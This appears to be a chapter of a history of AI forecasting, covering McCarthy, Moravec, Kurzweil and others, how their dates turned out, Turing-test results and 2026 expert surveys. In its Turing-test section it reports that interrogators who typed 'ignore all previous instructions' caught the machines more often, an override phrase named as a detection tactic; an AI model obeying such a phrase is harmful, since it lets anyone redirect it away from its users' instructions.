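During the 1970s, most AI researchers stopped predicting when human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed such machines as something to expect in the medium term, partly because they remembered what had happened to earlier forecasts. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Giving another date was unlikely to improve the field's reputation. Some researchers may still have had a year in mind, but Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

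Most of the people who gave dates extrapolated from trends in the speed and price of computers. Those who refused said that essential ideas were missing, and no one can predict when those ideas will arrive by extrapolating a trend.

### McCarthy's reasons for refusing

McCarthy had reportedly allowed ten years for building a fully intelligent machine. When they ran out in 1973, he wrote *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memo on what government funders needed to know. He was still certain that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can, because he thought intelligence was a mechanism and a computer can carry out any mechanism we understand. He admitted that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. He also wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a project with a substantial chance of producing it "in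 a specific time".

He guessed that the problem was about as hard as using DNA to design an artificial animal that had properties chosen in advance and would breed true. Progress in the theory of AI had been disappointing, but he thought it was no worse than progress in genetics before the discoveries about DNA. The comparison helps to explain why he refused to give a date. A geneticist in 1940 could not have said when somebody would work out how genes carry information, and the slow progress up to then would have been a poor guide to what followed.

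McCarthy was willing to forecast things that engineers more or less knew how to build. He thought nobody could promise that a project to match human vision would succeed, but that a development project could probably produce vision good enough for factories, weapons and cars.

By 1974, he was saying that conceptual breakthroughs would almost certainly be needed before anyone could estimate which programs remained to be written. He tried listing what a generally intelligent program would need to know, including how events happen in time, how its own actions affect them, and how to find things out, for instance by asking someone who might know a telephone number. He said that nobody could complete the list, and compared discussing the social effects of such machines to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch a rabbit.

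In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". This range rules out almost nothing, presumably on purpose. Treating each doubling of the wait as equally likely would give even odds by 2027, but nothing suggests that McCarthy had such a calculation in mind. Minsky later repeated McCarthy's line, although in 1967 he had allowed only a single generation.

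### Moravec and the price of a brain

Moravec reached the opposite conclusion as a student in McCarthy's own laboratory. In the 1976 essay where he estimated the brain's computing power at a million PDP-10s, he also calculated when people could afford that much. About $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so $1 million would buy a thousand of them. Prices would have to fall a thousandfold for the same sum to buy a million.

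The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into stoves, sewing machines and cars, and then the usual tenfold over the five years after that. This thousandfold drop would let a $1 million computer match the brain in about ten years.

Moravec (1978) allowed more time in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He calculated that 10,000 of the fastest scientific computers would together have the power of a brain, at a cost of $100 billion, which he considered too high. With prices falling tenfold every five years, the cost would drop to $10 million in twenty years.

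That gave him a date for the hardware. For "truly smart machines" he gave 2010, using an analogy with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so he expected the next step thirty years later. But Moravec chose the milestones, and different ones would give different gaps. The analogy also equates the programs of 1980 with simple vertebrates, whereas his own figures twenty years later put even a 100 MIPS robot level with a housefly.

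By 1998, Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s, more than thirty years later than he had in 1976. Three changes account for most of the difference. He had raised his estimate of the brain's power 250-fold, which adds twelve years if computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. He now required the computer to cost $1,000 rather than $1 million, which adds fifteen. He also dropped the extra tenfold price cut he had expected in the late 1970s, which adds another five. Together these changes add 32 years, moving the original date to about 2020.

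### An extrapolation with numbers

Moravec's 1998 figures show how this kind of forecast works. An individual AI program then had about 500 MIPS available, and he put the brain at 100 million MIPS, which is 200,000 times as much. Getting there takes 17.6 doublings. With a doubling every 18 months, the date is

1998 + 1.5 × log₂(100,000,000 / 500) = 1998 + 1.5 × 17.6 ≈ 2024

If the brain is 100 times more powerful than he thought, computers need another 6.6 doublings, which postpones the date by only ten years. The table shows the delay for other doubling times.

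| Doubling time | Brain = 100 million MIPS | Brain = 10 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2047 |

So large disagreements about the brain's computing power change the forecast date less than one might expect. Moravec's estimate and Schwartz's differ by a factor of 10,000, but if computers double in capacity every 18 months, that difference moves the date by only twenty years. The assumed growth rate matters a lot, and Moravec gave three different rates. He wrote that capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and roughly every 12 months in the late 1990s.

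Moravec's forecast also depended on the trend continuing. He noted that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had given detailed reasons why chips could not shrink much further, and that the industry had then solved every problem they raised. He thought similar warnings in 1996 would prove equally wrong. This was reasonable evidence that engineers underestimate their own industry, but he was sure of existing techniques for only about another decade. After that, he was relying on new kinds of component that worked in laboratories, mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero.

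Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess was going under, and he expected the highest peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, to go under within about fifty years. He did not claim that intelligence would arrive as soon as the hardware did.

He also thought that supercomputers would be powerful enough by about 2008 but that nobody would use one this way. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. But by his own account, people could copy whatever the machine learned to other machines, so the first one might be worth far more than one person's labour.

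### Kurzweil, Vinge and other forecasters

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for the blind, used the same method with different numbers in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992). He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A specialised neural computer from the Japanese company Ricoh performed 128 million calculations a second, about 150 million times fewer. He expected such machines to match the brain's speed in about twenty years.

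Kurzweil arrived at this early date by assuming that the computer's power would quadruple every 18 months. He reasoned that in that time a parallel machine could have twice as many components, each twice as fast. But ordinary computers had become faster partly by using more components, so he may have counted the same improvement twice. If the power only doubles every 18 months, his date moves from 2012 to 2033. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he kept the same figure for the brain but assumed that computer power would double every 12 months, which gave a date of around 2020.

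Kurzweil said that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence". He expected researchers to get much of the missing design by scanning brains and copying how the regions are wired. This was a further forecast, about scanners and neuroscience, and he gave no comparable calculation for it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement in hardware, but he also counted computer networks, links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain as possible routes, so his dates are not strictly for a machine. He mentioned a minority at a recent workshop who suspected that single neurons do far more than most people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten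 billion. Closing that gap would take about fifty years if computing power doubled every 18 months, and Vinge thought that in that case greater-than-human intelligence might never arrive.

The table collects the main dates, including those from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990).

| Year | Forecaster | What would exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
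| 1976–78 | Moravec | A $1 million computer as powerful as a brain | about 1986–88 |
| 1978 | Moravec | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 |
| 1988 | Moravec | A supercomputer as powerful as a brain, then a personal computer | 2010, then 2030 |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | A machine that passes Turing's test | 2020 to 2070 |
| 1992 | Kurzweil | A personal neural computer with the brain's speed, then its memory | 2012, then 2019 |
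| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| 1998 | Moravec | A home computer as powerful as a brain | before 2030 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | A machine with human-level intelligence | 2029 |

Half of these rows give a date for a computer, not for a mind.

Solomonoff and Waltz fall between those who gave dates and those who refused. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff set out six future milestones, ending with machines far more capable than one person. He estimated when each would come, but the schedule began with a general theory of problem solving, which nobody had yet. He also expected progress to speed up enormously once machines could do the work of the computer scientists improving them.

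Waltz also extrapolated from hardware. The four-millionfold hardware gap in his Daedalus essay would close around 2021 if computing became ten times cheaper every five years. But he saw "no way" to extend traditional AI methods to humanlike intelligence. A program with the rule that birds can fly needs an exception for penguins, then others for dead birds, birds with their feet in cement, and birds trained by electric shocks to stay on the ground, and the list never ends. Waltz preferred a program that compared each new case with thousands of stored ones. His version could suggest a diagnosis from similar patients, but it could not work out that a heavier patient needs a larger dose.

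Most of the people who gave dates in the 1990s worked outside mainstream AI. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 individual forecasts in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection to a close-knit group of futurists who had mostly met on mailing lists, and five to the earliest AI scientists. He warns that the collection's compilers had ties to the futurists and may have found their forecasts more easily than other people's.

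### Was it speed or ideas?

McCarthy did not think speed was the obstacle. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an FAQ on his website, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those would be machines from roughly the era of the PDP-10.

Moravec replied that AI programs had been limited to about 1 MIPS of computing power while ordinary computers became 100,000 times more powerful, so thirty years of slow progress was weak evidence of what faster machines could do. From 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles along roads.

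Faster machines also changed which methods worked best. At around 10 MIPS, the best programs for reading print used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned letter shapes from examples replaced them.

Moravec's view had some support from chess. McCarthy guessed in 1974 that the next big improvement would come from recognising general patterns on the board. In 1977, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open, and Moravec attributed much of its success to a computer about ten times faster than those used by earlier chess programs. McCarthy had bet the chess master David Levy in 1968 that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, though the Northwestern program took one game from him and drew another.

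In 1974, the best go program could not beat the weakest beginner, which supported McCarthy's view. He thought this was because go needs different mechanisms, such as judging parts of the board separately, rather than because people had worked on it less. He also gave an example of how much an idea can help. Abandoning refuted moves might cut the positions a chess program examines from a million to a thousand, a saving equal to fifteen years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling.

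Moravec liked to compare AI with flight. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics afterwards. The history of flight supports him less than he suggests. In December 1903, Samuel Langley's full-sized aeroplane, with an engine of about 52 horsepower, fell into the Potomac. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with 12 horsepower, because they had worked out how to control an aircraft.

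His better argument came from his own work on a program for steering a vehicle. Each change took hours to test, and he could not try many promising ideas because they would have made a run last days or weeks. If researchers find ideas by experiment, slow computers also cause a shortage of ideas.

Neither McCarthy nor Moravec could settle whether the old machines were fast enough without knowing what the correct program was. McCarthy's view implied that it would have run on one of them at a useful speed. But by Moravec's 1998 estimate, a PDP-10 would have needed about eight years to do what a brain does in one second, so nobody could have recognised a correct program by running it.

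### The expert-systems boom

Money returned to AI in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to one narrow job. Digital Equipment Corporation used the best-known one, R1, to work out the parts needed for each customer's computer, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont used 100 such systems, which saved it about $10 million a year. Sales across the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

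Money and excitement had come with forecasts of human-level machines in the 1960s, but there were very few such forecasts in the 1980s. Customers were paying for programs that did one job, and companies could sell them without claiming that they were a step towards anything else. The nearest thing to a deadline was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan announced in 1981 to build intelligent computers. It frightened the American and British governments into spending more, but it did not lead to a series of predictions that machines would match people.

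Many senior researchers also thought the new products contained little new science. According to a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. They meant this as a criticism and thought real advances would need breakthroughs in programming, but Moravec could have cited the same fact to support his own view.

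Older researchers were afraid of repeating the 1960s. Patrick Winston told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he now worried that romantic expectations would end in disappointment again. The same worry led to a panel at the field's main American conference in 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published discussion. The speakers included Schank and John McDermott, who had written R1.

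Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, described a "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. According to *A History of AI*, he asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which, five years later, the big strategic projects had led nowhere and all the start-ups had failed. Funding would then dry up, and researchers would rename their projects to hide any connection with AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". McDermott did not think it likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. He and his colleagues were worried about what customers and governments expected of the products on sale, and this worry had little to do with when a machine might match a person.

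### Narrower goals

Raj Reddy, who led speech research at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a list of grand challenges in his 1988 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. They included a world champion chess machine, a program that makes an important mathematical discovery, a telephone that translates between languages, and a car that avoids accidents. Human-level intelligence was not on the list. Most of these goals are specific enough that outsiders can tell whether they have been reached, and a team can work on a translating telephone without agreeing on what intelligence is. The most open-ended challenge was a self-organizing system that learns and discovers things for itself, which is close to the general learning program that Schwartz had found missing two years earlier.

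Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey and later headed Stanford's computer science department, thought the field had given up too much. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he wrote that AI had set out to build programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, but turned during the 1970s to what he called performance programs, which are very good at one specialised task. One reason he gave was that building general systems was "very hard".

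Nilsson thought this was about to change. He wanted researchers to build what he called "habile" systems, which would have broad but modest abilities and could learn a particular job after somebody put them to work. Such a system would not need to contain all the specialised programs the field had spent twenty years writing, because it could use them as tools, as people do.

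## How did the forecasts and the doubts turn out?

Most of the dates researchers gave before 1980 have passed. Forecasts of a single achievement or a given amount of computing power are the easiest to score, because people mostly agree about when the event happened.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer becomes world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | arguably 1996 |
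| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | not by then |
| Firschein's experts: a universal game player | 1980 | partly, in 2017 |
| Firschein's experts: a typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | mid-1980s | about 2016 |
| Minsky: artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | 1990s | not by then |
| Turing: the five-minute imitation game | about 2000 | by 2025 |
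| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | not by then |
| Moravec: a supercomputer as powerful as a brain | about 2008 | 2005 |
| Moravec: a home computer as powerful as a brain | before 2030 | nearly, by 2025 |

Some of these outcomes are matters of judgement. The theorem is the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1933. The program EQP proved it in 1996, but people had posed the question. The game player is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with separate training for each. Part of the forecast was that the game player would be taught as one would teach a person, but nobody taught AlphaZero that way.

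Simon and Newell had forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue took forty. It won mostly by searching, a method Simon and Newell already had. By Moravec's estimate, it was equivalent to 3 million MIPS at chess, about 75 million times the speed of an IBM 704. Their forecast may therefore have failed more because of the hardware than the method. The hope that a chess champion would be close to being a thinking machine also failed, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

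### Turing's five minutes

Turing's forecast came true about twenty-five years late. Jones and Bergen first released the results of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) in 2025. They tested large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online volunteers, took turns as interrogator and human witness and played 1,023 games.

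The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In some games they told the model little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison they included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple handwritten rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

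| Machine | Undergraduates | Online volunteers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing predicted that interrogators would choose correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time, so a machine needs to win at least 30 per cent of its games. Both models easily passed that threshold with the persona. Without it, they still reached 30 per cent overall but fell just short among the undergraduates.

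That standard is low, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the online volunteers. Some of them chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, that interrogators must do no better than guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly met it. The evidence for Llama 3.1 is weaker, because it won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, and a sample that small is compatible with a true win rate as low as 36 per cent.

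Because five minutes is also very short, the researchers ran another 396 fifteen-minute games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

A harder objection is that the interrogators rarely tested knowledge or reasoning. They did so in only 12 per cent of the five-minute games, and made small talk in 61 per cent. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. They were not experts, and nobody paid them for correct answers. The human witnesses had no coaching, while the best models had a script. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that the models won partly by making humanlike mistakes.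 Turing forecast how often an average interrogator would be right, so this doesn't affect the forecast's score, but it makes a correct forecast of the game weak evidence about human-level machine intelligence.

In 1952, Turing also forecast that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed a test with "no questions barred". A fifteen-minute chat with a volunteer does not meet that standard. If a machine convinces a determined jury before 2052, Turing will have been too pessimistic.

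Turing underestimated the storage needed. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at the usual 16 bits each. This is about 6,500 times the 10⁹ bits he thought would be enough, though a smaller model might also pass his test.

### The poll of 1972

Of the computer scientists in Michie's poll, 27 per cent wrongly expected a machine at adult human level by 1992. Another 32 per cent chose a date between then and 2022, and they were almost certainly wrong too. ChatGPT, the program that made language models famous, appeared only on 30 November 2022, and it could not do most of what an adult can. When Grace looked at the poll in 2015, only about a quarter of the answers had proved wrong, but the share is now almost certainly 59 per cent.

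Only the 42 per cent who expected to wait more than fifty years can still be right. They deserve limited credit, because their answer covered everything from 2023 to never. The median answer, 2022, was too early, though nobody yet knows by how much. It was still much closer than Simon's predicted date of 1980.

### Moravec's dates and today's prices

In the 1970s Moravec expected that by about 1987, $1 million would buy a computer that ran 4 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, his estimate for the brain at the time. The Cray-2 of 1985 ran about 2 × 10⁹ and cost over $10 million, so his forecast of speed per dollar was too high by a factor of more than 2,000.

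His 1998 forecast did far better. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in 2025 at $999, can perform about 5.6 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, a little over half that figure. An individual AI program in 1998 had about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second available, so capacity grew about 110,000-fold in 27 years. That is one doubling every 19 months, within the range of 12 to 24 months he had observed.

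The comparison makes his forecast look better than it was, for two reasons. The card reaches that speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once, and $1,000 does not cover the rest of the computer. He also thought that a brain needed 100 million megabytes of memory, about 6,000 times as much as the card's 16,000.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020. The 2025 graphics card is about 350 times too slow. Both men extrapolated the same trend. Moravec's forecast was closer because he chose a lower target and a slower growth rate, but this doesn't show whose estimate of the brain was right.

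### Common-sense knowledge

Bar-Hillel said in 1960 that machines would not translate as well as a good human translator in the foreseeable future, because they lacked everyday knowledge. He was right for more than fifty years. But he also said that no imaginable program could work out that a pen holding a toy box is a playpen and not a writing pen, and current language models do this easily.

A better measure is the test that researchers based on Winograd's sentence about the councilmen in 2012. They wrote about 150 pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The first programs to attempt the test did little better than guessing. By 2019 a language model with some extra training got about 90 per cent right.

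Language models acquire common-sense knowledge from text, as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. To continue a story about a boy and his toy box well, a model needs something like the knowledge that boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Nobody solved the problem by writing this knowledge down, as Lenat tried to do with Cyc. Dreyfus was therefore right that a list of explicit rules would not be enough, but his suggestion that a machine might need a human body and human needs looks wrong for written language. In Jones and Bergen's imitation games, questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful for identifying the machine.

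Robots still lag behind other AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Michie's walk to the tobacconist, which requires using everyday knowledge to act in the physical world, therefore remains a harder test than conversation.

### General learning

The best reason to distrust the early dates was probably the lack of a general learning program, which nobody had invented by 1980 or 1990.

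GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first widely known program that came close to Turing's child machine. After training only to predict text, it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums, often after seeing a few examples of the task. It relied on backpropagation to calculate how to adjust each weight, a 2017 network design called the transformer that made good use of parallel hardware, and text from the internet. Developers have since added training with rewards, so modern models learn from examples, from reward and punishment, and from instructions in ordinary language, all of which Turing proposed for his child machine.

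Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, lists the best scores at the end of 2025 on several standard tests, which cover a wide range of work. The best systems solved 82 per cent of a set of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions and completed 73 per cent of a set of simple office tasks on a computer. On a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the best score was slightly above the human experts' baseline. These systems were general-purpose language models, or programs built around them, and newer models have since done better.

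Language models still learn much less efficiently than people do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person who heard or read 50,000 words a day for thirty years would take in about 550 million words, about 20,000 times fewer. A model's weights also usually stop changing after training, so it can't get better at a job over several months as a new employee does, except by keeping notes. Language models now have the breadth that Nilsson wanted in his "habile" systems and can use other programs as tools, but they have only a limited ability to learn on the job.

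### The split in methods

The statistical side won most of the argument. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, recognised objects far better than its rivals, and within a few years neural networks had become the main method for speech recognition and translation too. Symbolic methods are now used mainly as tools. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined networks with search, and language models now write programs and use software to check mathematical proofs. Minsky would have approved of combining the methods, though he expected something other than the network to choose between them, and the network now usually makes that choice.

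It is harder to say how much the split delayed research. There was little work on networks between 1969 and 1986. If Papert was right that backpropagation did not need faster computers, researchers lost up to sixteen years on the basic method. But most of the applications that people now find impressive needed much faster computers, so they would have had to wait anyway. The split probably harmed the forecasts more than the technology, because someone who judged progress by symbolic programs in 1972 was watching methods that would not lead to today's systems.

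### Throughput

Slow hardware held the field back at least as much as Moravec claimed. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a PDP-10 about 25 billion years and ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, 10,000 years.

McCarthy could still be right that the old computers were fast enough, since nobody can rule out an undiscovered program that needs much less computation. His claim also seems more plausible for running a mind than for training one. Llama 3.1 needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so ASCI Red could have run it at roughly one token a second, if the weights were compressed to one byte each to fit in memory. A PDP-10 would have taken more than three weeks per token. Training the model on ASCI Red would have taken over a million years. The hardware of 1997 could therefore almost have run a machine that passed Turing's five-minute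 test, but only if somebody had supplied the 405 billion weights.

Moravec's estimate for the brain gives another comparison. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so the arithmetic for a brain's first thirty years is

10¹⁴ instructions a second × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²³ instructions

The next table sets this beside Epoch AI's estimates of the computation that went into training three models.

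| Model | Year | Training operations | Multiple of thirty brain-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 400 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 |

By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, training GPT-3 took more computation than an adult's brain has performed, but GPT-3 was far less capable than an adult. Either Moravec's estimate was too low or the training is inefficient, and both may be true. At Schwartz's figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁷ operations in thirty years, and even Grok 4's training used only half as many. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its initial structure. A forecast that human-level machines would arrive when a training run first matched Moravec's estimate for a lifetime of brain computation would have pointed to about 2020, which now looks too early.

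### Have machines reached human level?

Researchers disagree in 2026 about whether machines have reached human-level intelligence. In February the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have. They cited the models' breadth of abilities, including passing the Turing test, and said that critics demand a perfection or universality that no individual person has. Their objection has some merit, since no one can do every job and few people can solve the problems that the best models now solve.

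The argument that AI has not reached human level rests mostly on its performance in long, messy work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent success, based on the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. An employee who could be trusted only with jobs of that length would need a lot of supervision. Epoch AI adds that test problems tend to be clean and give quick feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. GPT-4.5 also needed instructions on how to seem human, although it had already been told that it was playing an imitation game.

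Most experts do not expect the question to be settled soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave the same 80 per cent chance and a median year of 2047.

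These dates depend on that demanding definition. No person is better than nine tenths of the professionals in every occupation, so a machine could match an ordinary adult's mind long before it met the definition. But the definition is easier to meet than human level in one respect, because it leaves out physical work. 80,000 Hours points out that a definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus is too easy to meet, since a model could satisfy it while being unable to do most remote jobs.

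The panel may also be too cautious. When the survey opened, the record on METR's 80 per cent measure was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Mythos nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

Forecasting a year ahead is much easier than forecasting decades ahead, because forecasters can extend existing trends. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had predicted the results for 2025. Their median forecast for the machine-learning problems was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They did worse on cybersecurity, where they expected 62 per cent and the result was 82, and on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where they expected $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Half of the forecasters thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half predicted 2025 no better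 than those who gave later dates, so accuracy over one year is little evidence of whose long-range date is right.

### Do people always say twenty years?

According to a common joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 dated predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They also tested the idea that forecasters choose a date just before their own death, in time to be saved by the new technology. That idea fitted the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

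Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups, and the "experts" included Brad Darrach, a reporter for *Life*.

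Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though the numbers are small. People who believe that AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so the first row can't show that specialists know more. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly. The arguments for that conclusion still hold after the correction: experts disagree widely with each other, many of their predicted dates have already proved wrong, and they get almost no feedback to learn from. In 2017 MIRI added a warning about the error to the 2012 paper.

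AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection. It has 65 predictions, after duplicates, survey results and statements about other things were removed and some missing predictions were added. The predicted wait for human-level AI is about the same in predictions made before 2000 as in later ones, except that all six predictions from before 1980 gave less than the overall median of 30 years. If those six were a random sample, which they were not, the chance of this would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent.

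Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions are probably as bad as the failed ones, because both put human-level AI a similar number of years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people said human-level AI was ten, twenty and thirty years away. By the end of 2010, all three of the ten-year groups have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though the mix of predictions never changed, because some of the longer ones have not had time to fail.

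Forecasts that always put the breakthrough the same number of years away also don't prove that people are guessing. A sensible forecaster who thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year should keep saying, until it happens, that there is an even chance of one within about 23 years.

### How quotations distort the record

Muehlhauser concludes that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. He also doubts that the 65 predictions are a fair sample of expert opinion. Early AI scientists, futurists of the 1990s and 23 people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 make up about 70 per cent of the collection.

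A record of public statements can badly mislead if optimists are more likely to publish their forecasts. Suppose that the 67 people in the 1972 poll included 18 who expected human-level machines within twenty years and 49 who did not, and that half of the optimists published a date but only a tenth of the others did. Readers would find nine optimistic forecasts and about five cautious ones, so 65 per cent of the published forecasts would come from 27 per cent of the people. These publication rates are invented, but AI Impacts found that dates from surveys do tend to be about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, though the gap varies a lot between surveys.

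People who retell the forecasts select among them a second time. A writer who wants to show that experts were foolish will choose a short sentence with an early date and leave out McCarthy's "five to 500 years" and Shannon's remark that smarter machines were a long way off. The chosen sentence also loses its context. Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" usually appears without the passage on the jobs that people would keep, and the *Life* quotation usually appears without Minsky's denial.

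Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the question for less than fifteen hours and mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce, especially once Dreyfus's paper was available. He is guessing with hindsight, but Pierce heard McCarthy and Minsky make their case in person in 1961 and said he was "not at all converted".
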